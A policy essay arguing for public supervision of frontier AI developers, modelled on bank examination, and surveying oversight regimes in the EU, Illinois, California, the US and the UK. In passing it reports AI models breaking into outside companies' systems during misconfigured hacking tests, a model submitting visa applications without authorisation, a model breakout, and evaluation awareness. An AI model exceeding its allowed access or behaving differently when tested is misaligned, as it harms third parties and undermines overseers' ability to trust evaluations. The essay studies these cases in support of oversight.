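# How supervisors can examine frontier AI models without depending on the developer's own tests

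## What a supervisory examination is and why a developer's own tests are not enough

In a supervisory examination, a public body examines the risks a company runs and how it controls them. Examiners read the company's records, interview its staff and run their own tests. American states began supervising banks in the early 1800s, and the federal government followed in 1863. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The companies that train them still do most of the safety testing themselves.

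To check a frontier AI developer's claim that its new model is safe to release, an outsider has to find out which tests the developer ran, how hard it pushed the model in them, and what it left out of the published account.

### How developers report their tests, and how the reports can mislead

Developers publish their results mainly in two forms, system cards and risk reports. A system card comes out with a particular model and describes its behaviour, risks and testing. A risk report covers a company's models together, including unreleased ones, and argues for a conclusion about how dangerous they are. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried out a risk report in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that led to catastrophe was very low but not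 negligible. Anthropic published it with an internal review and an outside review by METR, an organisation that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety practices.

Anthropic now issues a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The August 2026 edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), is 186 pages long. Its section on misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend) contains eight claims, the arguments for them, a list of limitations, and Claude's review of the whole assessment. Much of this evidence could only come from inside the company, but it can still mislead an outside reader.

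A developer's own tests are not enough partly because the developer chooses them. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models to argue that there was very little risk of catastrophe from the models automating research and development. METR (2026) thought the survey showed little about the overall level of risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. METR also pointed out that the argument overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up AI research while people still do part of it. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that by August the company's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, meaning that models score so near the top that the results no longer distinguish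 between levels of ability.

A test result depends on the tester's effort as much as on the choice of test. A score shows what a model achieved under particular conditions, so it indicates the model's minimum ability but reveals little about its maximum. Specialists use the term elicitation for efforts to draw out more of that ability through better prompts, more attempts, software tools or further training. A developer that hopes to release a model has little commercial reason to spend another month improving its performance at something dangerous. Developers routinely remove some obstacles, such as the released model's safeguards when they test hacking skill, but a reader usually cannot tell how much further they went. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation, or whether the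 company softened or withheld bad results.

A developer can withhold evidence openly. METR spent part of autumn 2026 studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, with extensive access to non-public data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the material could help other developers go faster, which may well be right. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but anyone outside the two organisations has to take those conclusions largely on trust.

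Gaps that the developer does not know about are harder to guard against. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking tests that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts, and that staff noticed the omission only in August, while assembling material to share with METR. That set contained a fourth incident, seven months old. Anthropic found this incident itself, because it had to put its files in order for an outside organization. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. In the August risk report, the company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated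 filter against dangerous use, that it had not noticed earlier.

None of this shows that Anthropic's conclusions were wrong. METR agreed with the February report that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. Other evidence persuaded it, including its own evaluations of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. In its autumn *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that catastrophic risk was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A public body with only the developer's reports would have reached the right conclusion in the first case without good grounds, and might have missed a warning in the second.

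Brundage and colleagues give two reasons why self-assessment is weak. People inside a company share assumptions and may stop voicing doubts, and the company has to decide when a model is too risky to release while competing on capability and speed. Brundage and colleagues also cite pre-release testing by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found safety problems that developers then fixed.

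### What supervision is

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills defines supervision as the combination of strong powers to gather information and discretion to act on it. A supervisor can read internal documents, question employees at any level, examine a product before it reaches the market and require changes. The law has to grant these powers, and they continue from year to year.

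Bank supervisors check whether banks follow the rules, much as a building inspector checks a structure against a code, but they also press banks to change practices that no rule forbids. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, explains why they need to. Environmental regulators can measure what comes out of a chimney and compare it with a legal limit, but no one can observe a bank's probability of failure. A rule that capped it at, say, 1% would be impossible to monitor, so regulators instead set limits on things they can observe, such as how much capital a bank holds to absorb losses.

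Substitutes of this kind stop tracking what they stand for. Tarullo's example is the credit line, a bank's promise to lend on request. Early international capital rules required no capital against lines of up to one year and some capital against longer ones. Banks responded by writing many lines that lasted just under a year. They complied with the rule but carried more risk than its drafters had allowed for. Later rules covered all committed lines, and some banks reportedly now offer "uncommitted" ones with an informal assurance that the money will be there. Only someone inside the bank can see these assurances. Silicon Valley Bank had mostly complied with the rules that applied to it before it failed in March 2023.

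A test score is a substitute in this sense. Suppose a law barred the release of any model that scored above a certain mark on a test of hacking skill. The law would limit the score, but the danger would also depend on factors outside the test, such as the tools that users attach to the model, skills that the test does not cover, and the strength of the safeguards. Someone has to judge how well the score still reflects the danger, and this is the distinctive part of a supervisor's work.

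A financial audit is narrower than a supervisory examination. An auditor, whom the company normally pays, checks that the company's statements are accurate and that it meets a stated standard. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to check AI developers' safety claims in the same way, with deep access to non-public information and the freedom to set their own measures. An auditor can refuse to endorse a claim but cannot order the company to change what it does.

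A one-off evaluation is narrower still because it measures a model at one moment. Developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Evaluators also tend to work on the developer's terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of its August report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, but a supervisor would not have needed its permission.

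A dispute over the difference began in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access, citing the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot take back. The objection is correct under Wills's definition, because this kind of access gives evaluators information but not the power to act on it. The access may still be worth having, since the fourth hacking incident came to light through a much looser arrangement.

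Supervision has its own record of failure. Wills lists the main dangers as arbitrary decisions, deference to the industry and the security risk of storing companies' secrets. Tarullo argues that bank supervision is prone to serious periodic failures, even under leaders who believe in it.

### Bank examination, model validation and stress testing

Bank supervisors have three established ways of checking a firm's account of itself, and the broadest is the examination. Examiners collect loan files, internal risk reports and managers' explanations from the bank, then form their own judgement of its condition. For the largest banks, a dedicated team does this all year round. In the United States, examiners rate a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on each of six components, including capital, management and liquidity, and also give it an overall rating. A bank with a poor rating pays more for deposit insurance,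 needs approval to change its directors or senior managers, and has to plan how it will correct the faults.

In model validation, people who did not build a model check that it is sound and fit for its stated use. "Model" here means a statistical tool, such as a formula that estimates how many borrowers will default. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other bank regulators to replace guidance from 2011, divides the work into three parts: validators assess the model's design and assumptions, compare its outputs with what later happened, and keep monitoring it as conditions change. They get the design documents, data and original test results from the builders, and produce a separate account of the model's errors and limits, sometimes by comparing it with a rival model. Banks normally arrange this work themselves. Under the guidance, the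 reviewers should have enough standing to get a model changed, which it calls effective challenge.

The guidance is not binding, and it leaves out generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. To apply its method to AI developers, a validator would need to check the developer's set of tests. These tests are the closest counterpart to a bank's default model because both measure risk. The frontier model itself is the source of the risk that the tests measure.

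In a supervisory stress test, the supervisor uses its own models to estimate how each firm would fare under the same severe conditions. The Federal Reserve does this every year for large banks, a practice that began in the aftermath of the 2007–2009 financial crisis. It collects detailed data on each bank's loans, securities and income. It then writes a scenario, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, and calculates the losses each bank would suffer and the capital it would have left. Because the Federal Reserve does the calculation, the results are comparable between banks and do not depend on any bank's assessment of itself. According to Tarullo, the tests have often raised the amount of capital that large banks must in effect hold. Under pressure from those banks, the Federal Reserve announced in December 2024 that it would put its scenarios out for public comment, which gives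 the banks an early look at the test.

Juneja and Sane (2026), in *Supervising what you cannot inspect*, propose something similar for the AI systems that banks use. The supervisor would build up its own test cases from incidents, complaints and past examinations and run them on every important system, so that a fault found at one bank would become a test for all the others.

### How far the comparison with banks holds

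Banks and AI developers are both hard to assess from the outside. A bank's balance sheet shows investors how much it has lent but not how carefully, and careless loans can perform well for years until a recession. A system card reports a model's test scores but leaves out most of the conditions behind them, and a flaw in the model may stay hidden until circumstances trigger it.

Both industries also change quickly. A bank can redirect its money to a new kind of lending much faster than a manufacturer can rebuild a factory. Anthropic disclosed two unreleased successors to its Claude Mythos 5 model in its August report, and SiliconANGLE reported that staff were already relying heavily on one of them to write software and generate training data. An outsider who tested only the company's public products would have missed both. In both industries, much of the harm falls on people with no say in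 the decision. A bank's failure can cost society more than its shareholders lose, and the victims in the four hacking incidents were companies that had no part in Anthropic's tests.

The comparison is weaker on measurement. Bank losses and capital are both measured in dollars, so supervisors can compare them directly. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, but no agreed standard defines what probability or amount of harm separates the two. AI also has no equivalent of the capital ratio, through which regulators have already decided how much risk society will accept in exchange for more lending. Tarullo argues that without such a rule, supervisors have to strike that balance themselves, as American bank examiners in effect did in the 1960s. An AI supervisor would start in the same position, with much more discretion than a modern bank examiner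 and less basis for justifying how it used that discretion.

AI supervisors also have less history to draw on than bank regulators. Those regulators decide how much capital a type of loan needs by looking at how such loans have performed, and validators compare the forecasts of a bank's model with actual results. There are no past cases of the worst harms people fear from AI. Smaller incidents give some evidence, but how a model behaved in a misconfigured hacking test may be a poor guide to what a more capable one would do with access to a laboratory's own computers.

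Juneja and Sane add that an old-fashioned credit scorecard was a short, fixed list of factors that an examiner could read and trace to documents, whereas AI models keep changing, behave probabilistically and are hard to inspect fully. They are writing about banks that rent their AI from other companies. Part of the difficulty goes away for a developer, which holds the model and its training records and could freeze a version for examiners to study. Even so, nobody can predict everything a model will do from its internal numbers.

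The last difference is that an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and act accordingly, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A bank's managers may tidy up before an inspection, but an examiner's presence does not change the loans themselves. In its own August assessment, Anthropic listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

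## Giving the supervisor the power to examine

An examiner needs access to a model before testing it. National banks in the United States cannot refuse to admit their examiners, because Congress wrote the examiners' powers into law in 1864. At the end of 2026, no public body in the United States or Britain had a comparable power over AI developers, while the European Commission had part of such a power.

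### What a bank examiner may demand

Section 481 of title 12 of the U.S. Code, *Appointment of examiners; examination of member banks, State banks, and trust companies*, governs the examination of national banks. It directs the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal official in charge of these banks, to appoint examiners and have them examine each one as often as the Comptroller thinks necessary. An examiner may look into "all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers and agents under oath.

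The examiner does not have to suspect wrongdoing or name the documents in advance, which helps when the company has missed the problem. In July 2026 nobody outside Anthropic could have asked for the hacking-test transcripts that its search had skipped, because nobody knew of them. An examiner entitled to see everything could have asked for a list of all test runs and compared it with the list of runs searched.

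In 1933 Congress let bank examiners inspect a bank's affiliates, the companies tied to it by ownership, through which banks had run much of their securities business. If an affiliate refuses to cooperate, the bank owes up to $5,000 a day, which is little for a large bank, but it can also lose the charter it needs to operate. An AI law would also need to cover affiliates, or a developer could move its riskiest training runs to a sister company.

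The Comptroller may also publish a bank's examination report if the bank has not acted on the Comptroller's recommendations within 120 days, after giving the bank 90 days' notice. Publication is a serious threat because depositors who read a bad report may withdraw their money.

Normally the reports and ratings stay secret. They belong to the agency, including any copies in the bank's files, and the bank may not disclose them without permission. The Freedom of Information Act exempts them from public requests. Secrecy keeps a poor rating from starting a run, and it gives bank staff less reason to hide problems from the examiner. Since 2006 a bank has also been able to give its supervisor legally privileged documents, such as a lawyer's memo about a trading loss, without losing the right to withhold them from people who sue it. An AI developer that shows such a memo to a private evaluator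 may lose that right. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026), a study of giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, lists fear of legal exposure among developers' likely objections.

Before 1966, American bank regulators had few ways to act on what examiners found. They could give advice, and if the bank ignored it they could try to revoke its charter or, from 1935, end its deposit insurance. Either step would usually destroy the bank, so regulators could not credibly threaten it over a moderate fault. The Financial Institutions Supervisory Act of 1966 let them issue cease-and-desist orders, which require a bank to stop an unsafe practice and repair the damage. The agency must normally serve notice and offer a hearing first, and the bank can appeal to a federal court. In an emergency, the agency can issue a temporary order at once. Congress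 added civil fines in 1978, and in 1989 it raised the maximum to $1 million a day for the worst violations.

American action on AI in the summer of 2026 looked more like the period before 1966. In June the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Anthropic said it would disable both for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Less than three weeks later, the Commerce Department was letting them return (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*). An export control can take a product off the market, but it gives nobody the right to read the developer's test records or to order a smaller correction.

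### What governments could demand of AI developers at the end of 2026

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to giving a supervisor the powers of a bank examiner. Under Article 91, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself. The Commission can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. Under Article 93, it can ask the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

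A provider that refuses any of this, or supplies misleading information, faces a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Unlike the Comptroller, who can examine a bank at any time, the Commission can evaluate a model only if it has found the provider's information insufficient or is investigating a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's panel of scientists. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 provides for questioning staff under oath. The Act applies to models that a company puts on the European market, so a model sold only to American customers probably falls outside it. Many models that developers use only internally may fall outside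 it too.

Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. As Charnock and colleagues point out, an appendix to its safety chapter commits signatories to having independent external evaluators test their models. The developer chooses the evaluators and can go without them in some cases, such as when an early search finds nobody qualified.

Illinois has gone further than any other American state. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law's heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. From 2028, the law requires these developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic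 risks, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. To protect its secrets, the developer may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises.

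The audit tests compliance with the law, which largely means checking whether the company followed the framework it wrote, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general get the audit report with the developer's redactions, although another clause covers the case where they receive an unredacted copy. Neither has the power to send its own examiners into the company.

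The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is about 80 minutes of sales, while the maximum European fine would be $600 million. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. The definition is narrow and covers cases such as a loss of control that injures someone, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Claude's four break-ins during misconfigured tests would probably not have qualified.

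Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and structure of California's SB 53. The Californian law, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish their frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It does not require an audit. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that it was dropped during months of negotiations that the industry strongly influenced.

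Federal testing remained voluntary, and the government cannot compel developers to take part. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework to test whether frontier models can carry out cyberattacks, and that a White House official said in August the framework was complete.

In September six developers signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord was also voluntary, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

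The administration's tone hardened in October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had used government and other systems without authorisation. One model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form. The administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by telling all AI companies that they must report and fix security incidents, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The task force called this a national security obligation but specified no penalty or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

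The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023, has no legal right of access to developers' models. Leading developers have voluntarily let it test their models before release.

| Regime | Who may make demands | What they may demand | Penalty for refusing | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US national banks | Comptroller of the Currency | All the bank's affairs, testimony under oath, affiliates' records | $5,000 a day and possible loss of charter if an affiliate refuses; orders and fines under other laws | In force |
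| EU AI Act | European Commission | Documents, information, access to the model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor whom the developer hires | Materials the audit reasonably requires | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Nobody may examine; developers report | Published framework, incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
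| US cyber-testing framework | Nobody | Nothing; testing by invitation | None | Complete since August 2026 |
| US incident reporting | White House task force | Reports and correction of incidents | None specified | Announced October 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nobody | Nothing; access by agreement | None | Operating since 2023 |

### The dispute over British access

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to Politico, which reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners, and that this had been the policy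 for every new frontier model.

Anthropic appears to have complied with the White House's restriction on giving Britain early access to models. It had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, saying that only a set of American organisations could use it for now. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, so American developers could again give Britain early access without defying the White House (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

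The British institute is by some accounts the best-funded government AI body in the world, yet it lost access to an important new model for a few weeks, apparently because another country's government requested it. The institute had no legal remedy, and a British statute might not have helped much, because Anthropic was not yet offering Mythos 5.1 in Britain. A foreign supervisor's main leverage is its power to keep a company out of its market, and this leverage is weakest before the company offers its product there.

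Bank supervisors faced a similar problem in 1974, when the failure of Bankhaus Herstatt, a German bank, caused losses to banks abroad. The next year the Basel Committee, a group of supervisors from the main financial centres, agreed on how to divide the supervision of a bank between its home country and the other countries where it did business. Countries have no such agreement for supervising AI developers.

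American testers were under political control as well. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal for this. CAISI could presumably still test models and tell officials what it found. But if American agencies test first and publish nothing, and British testers have to wait, everyone else must rely on the developer's own account for longer.

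### Who should do the examining

A public supervisor can use government examiners, private examiners whom the government licenses, or evaluators whom the developer hires or invites. All three might run identical tests, but they differ in what happens when a developer refuses a request or dislikes a result.

A public supervisor has legal powers that the others lack, and it can see every developer's records, so it can notice when one developer has skipped a test that the rest treat as routine. The American and British episodes exposed its weaknesses. It needs technical staff whom developers can pay far more, and it answers to politicians who may want to keep its results quiet or use its access as leverage in negotiations.

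Under a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", the federal government would license and oversee private "independent verification organizations", and large developers would have to hire one to audit them, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Virginia has ordered a study of a similar scheme. Licensing gives examiners a reason to be careful beyond keeping their clients, because a firm that approves shoddy work could be put out of business. But each developer would still choose and pay its own examiner, so a strict firm might have no customers. The Illinois law has the same weakness and lacks the safeguard of a licence. It bars fees that depend on the result, but it does not stop a developer from hiring a different auditor the following year.

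A more industry-friendly variant is a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may permit industry leaders to set one up. Its members would know the technology well, but they would be writing the standards for their own products.

Evaluators working by invitation have already seen more of developers' internal systems than most public bodies have. They need no legislation and can start within weeks, but the developer decides how much access they get. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside organisations investigating a breakout by OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026 could not query the model involved. Their study recommends that such evaluators see whatever equivalent employees see, that developers give reasons for any refusal,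 and that evaluators take serious concerns to a government body if the company's board fails to resolve them. That last step is of little use unless the government body can act on the concern.

The designs can be combined, and probably should be. Article 92 of the EU Act already allows this, since the Commission can appoint private experts and back them with its legal powers. The important choice is who appoints and dismisses the examiner. If the supervisor does, a developer gains little by complaining that the examiner is too demanding.

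### The case for supervisory discretion

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Wills argues that a government should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work, where the goal outweighs the dangers of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could succeed. Wills argues that supervision of frontier AI developers meets all three conditions.

The argument that only supervision would work rests mostly on uncertainty. The technology changes quickly, so a detailed rule may soon be out of date. Many of the worst risks are still speculative, so a strict rule might forbid something harmless. Liability law makes companies pay after harm happens, which is a poor remedy for a catastrophe. A supervisor can watch first and impose requirements when it learns something that justifies them. Wills also points out that supervisors could learn about abilities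 that a developer has not made public and how the developer uses AI in its own work.

AI developers need no charter, so Wills proposes that the law forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. The supervisor would begin with regular reports on the company's activities, safety measures and test results. It would ask further questions where something looked worrying, and pass on good practices from one developer to another. If it found a serious risk, it could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's licence. Companies would have a reason to be open, because the supervisor could intervene less in companies it trusted.

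Kevin Werbach and Peter Conti-Brown's "Supervising Risk" (2026) also looks to older industries for a model. Charnock and colleagues list it with Wills's work among those suggesting that AI risk management could learn from industries that use on-site reviews, but they note that none of these works explains what employee-like access for evaluators should involve in practice. On-site inspection is common in nuclear power, meat production, drug manufacturing and banking, so letting officials into a company that can cause serious harm would not be unusual.

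The hardest condition to satisfy in Wills's three-part test is that supervision could succeed. Discretion is only useful to an official who can tell a dangerous result from a harmless one. The record of bank supervision also gives reason to doubt that discretion can make up for missing rules. Tarullo notes a fair degree of consensus that outdated rules and the banks' own poor risk management were the main causes of the 2007–2009 financial crisis, though supervisors' failures played a part.

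### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that officials may use their discretion arbitrarily, and American policy in 2026 gave critics plenty of examples. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The administration also imposed export controls and lifted them within weeks, then did much the same with the restriction on British testing. A developer could reasonably worry that a supervisor with access to all its records would give a hostile government another way to punish it.

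Defenders can answer that a government without a supervisory law made these decisions. A statute could list the purposes for which the supervisor may act, require written reasons, and let the developer appeal to a court, as the 1966 Act did for cease-and-desist orders. This is a good answer for formal orders but a weaker one for informal pressure, which supervisors use for much of their work. A company that expects to face the same examiners next year may give in to a demand that it could have defeated in court. Legal safeguards would therefore reduce the danger of arbitrary treatment but not remove it, and they would be less effective if the president could dismiss the head of the agency at will.

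Another objection is the burden on companies. Wills accepts that supervision can leave companies unsure what the law requires, that overzealous officials could block useful products, and that the scope of supervision tends to grow. The proposed remedy is to cover only the developers of the most capable systems and only the gravest risks. The Illinois law sets its thresholds this way. It also lets a developer comply by following an equivalent federal law, once the state has designated one, which would spare companies some duplicate audits. Delay is harder to avoid, and a few weeks can matter a great deal to a company racing its competitors. A supervisor that follows a model through its development should need less time at the end than one that first sees it just before release.

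Reducing the burden of supervision also has risks. The Federal Reserve has recently been cutting supervisory staff and setting a higher bar for enforcement. In *The Hidden Risks of Simplifying US Bank Supervision*, Seru (2026), a finance professor at Stanford, warns that this could make it harder for regulators to spot emerging risks when banks already have hidden losses. A narrow list of things to check would probably miss more in AI than in banking, because AI's risks are newer and the measurements are poorer.

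The remaining worry is leaks, because a supervisor that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target for hackers and foreign governments, and a stolen copy of a model cannot be recalled. The best protection is to leave the most sensitive material with the developer. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators on the developer's premises can work under stronger physical controls than remote evaluators, but may also come across more secrets by accident. American law already makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets they learn at work.

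When a supervisor publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it is doing its job. An AI developer has no depositors who might start a run, so there is less reason to keep its examination reports secret than a bank's. For private evaluators, Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer would have only a narrow right to redact, and the evaluator would say whether the redactions affect the conclusions. A statute could require the same of a public supervisor, with enough delay for the developer to fix a dangerous fault before the report is published.

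## Staffing the examination and keeping examiners independent

An AI supervisor with full legal powers would still need staff able to use them, and many of the people who understand frontier models best work for developers or used to. Bank supervision offers evidence on how much examiners matter and how they come to defer to the companies they oversee.

### The skills an examination team needs

An examination needs several kinds of specialist, because no single person could do the whole job. Model evaluators know how to draw out a model's abilities, so they can judge whether the developer's testers tried hard enough. Security specialists check who could copy the model and whether a test environment is sealed off. A security specialist might have noticed the open internet connection in Anthropic's hacking tests. Statisticians work out what conclusions a result can support, for instance whether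 thirty failed attempts at a task are enough to call a model incapable of it. Subject experts judge what a general evaluator cannot, such as whether a model's laboratory instructions would work.

Examiners also have to be good at talking to people. Tarullo quotes Michael Hsu, a former acting Comptroller of the Currency, who lists curiosity, "a nose for b.s." and tolerance for tough conversations among a supervisor's qualities. Someone examining an AI model might ask an engineer which test result was most surprising and what happened to the runs missing from the report.

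Few people combine technical skill with knowledge of how to audit a company, and developers often hire those who do. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, would address this shortage with "dream teams" drawn from audit firms, security-testing companies, AI safety nonprofits and universities (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). Such a team still needs a leader who can connect its members' findings. For example, a misconfigured test is both a security fault and a reason to doubt the score.

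Training new examiners will be slow. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a field with no stable scientific consensus, so a recruit cannot learn the work from a manual the way a junior bank examiner learns to review loan files.

### Staff numbers and costs

The Federal Reserve System's supervisory staff grew by about half, from 2,448 in 2001 to about 3,700 in 2022, according to Tarullo. Between 1999 and 2024, the combined assets of the five largest American banking groups more than tripled after inflation, and their business became more complicated. An examiner who once checked whether borrowers could repay their loans may now have to assess a bank's use of derivatives. Tarullo thinks it very unlikely that the average supervisor at a large bank has the expertise to detect risks that the rules miss. After Signature Bank failed in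 2023, its federal supervisor admitted that it had struggled to staff the team responsible for the bank.

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve announced a 30% staff cut at the Board's supervision division in Washington, which had close to 500 people and oversees the examiners at the regional Reserve Banks. Many experienced supervisors have since left the banking agencies.

Public bodies that test AI are much smaller. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff, but many worked on research, industrial policy and other parts of the AI Act. Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024. METR had a few dozen staff and received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding scheme. These figures are at least a year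 old and count different things, so they are only a rough guide to scale.

Pay is a harder problem than headcount. The British institute advertised technical jobs in 2025 at up to about £145,000, which is high for the civil service but a fraction of what a senior researcher can earn at a frontier developer. The best bank supervisors also give up much higher pay, but bank regulators have a larger pool to recruit from, because banks employ far more people with the relevant skills than AI developers do.

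The cost of a serious examination agency would be modest. Kahn reports that AVERI, a think tank Brundage founded to promote AI audits, wants $13 million to pay for 14 staff and two years of operations, or about $460,000 per person per year. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest banking groups. Teams of that size for five frontier developers would need 75 to 100 people and cost roughly $35 million to $46 million a year at AVERI's rate. AVERI does not test models itself, so computing would cost extra. Even twice the higher figure would be less than half a percent of the revenue of one developer that earned $20 billion a year.

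### Whether examiners make a difference

Examiners spend the most time on the banks that worry them most, so simply comparing closely examined banks with others would make supervision look harmful. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) avoids this problem by using differences between the Federal Reserve's twelve districts, whose boundaries date from 1913. In 2014 the largest banking group in the St. Louis district had $26 billion in assets, while the largest in the New York district had $2.6 trillion. A $20 billion bank would rank near the top by size in St. Louis and far down the list in New York. If Fed managers in each district concentrate on the largest banks there, two similar banks will get different amounts of attention for reasons unrelated to risk.

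The researchers checked this with examiners' time records from 2006 to 2014. They used each bank's size, complexity, performance and rating to predict how many hours it should receive, then compared the prediction with the recorded hours. The largest banks in each district, roughly the top five, received more than twice the predicted hours. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog, had reported a difference of only 15 to 50% from an early version of the study, so the estimate depends heavily on the method.

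Hirtle and colleagues then matched these banks with similar ones that ranked lower in other districts. The closely watched banks had bad-loan ratios 15 to 25% lower and steadier earnings, and they held up better in downturns. They were just as profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly. A 20% increase in supervisory hours was associated with a 9 to 10% fall in earnings volatility. The researchers estimated that this moved a bank as far from default as an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital would.

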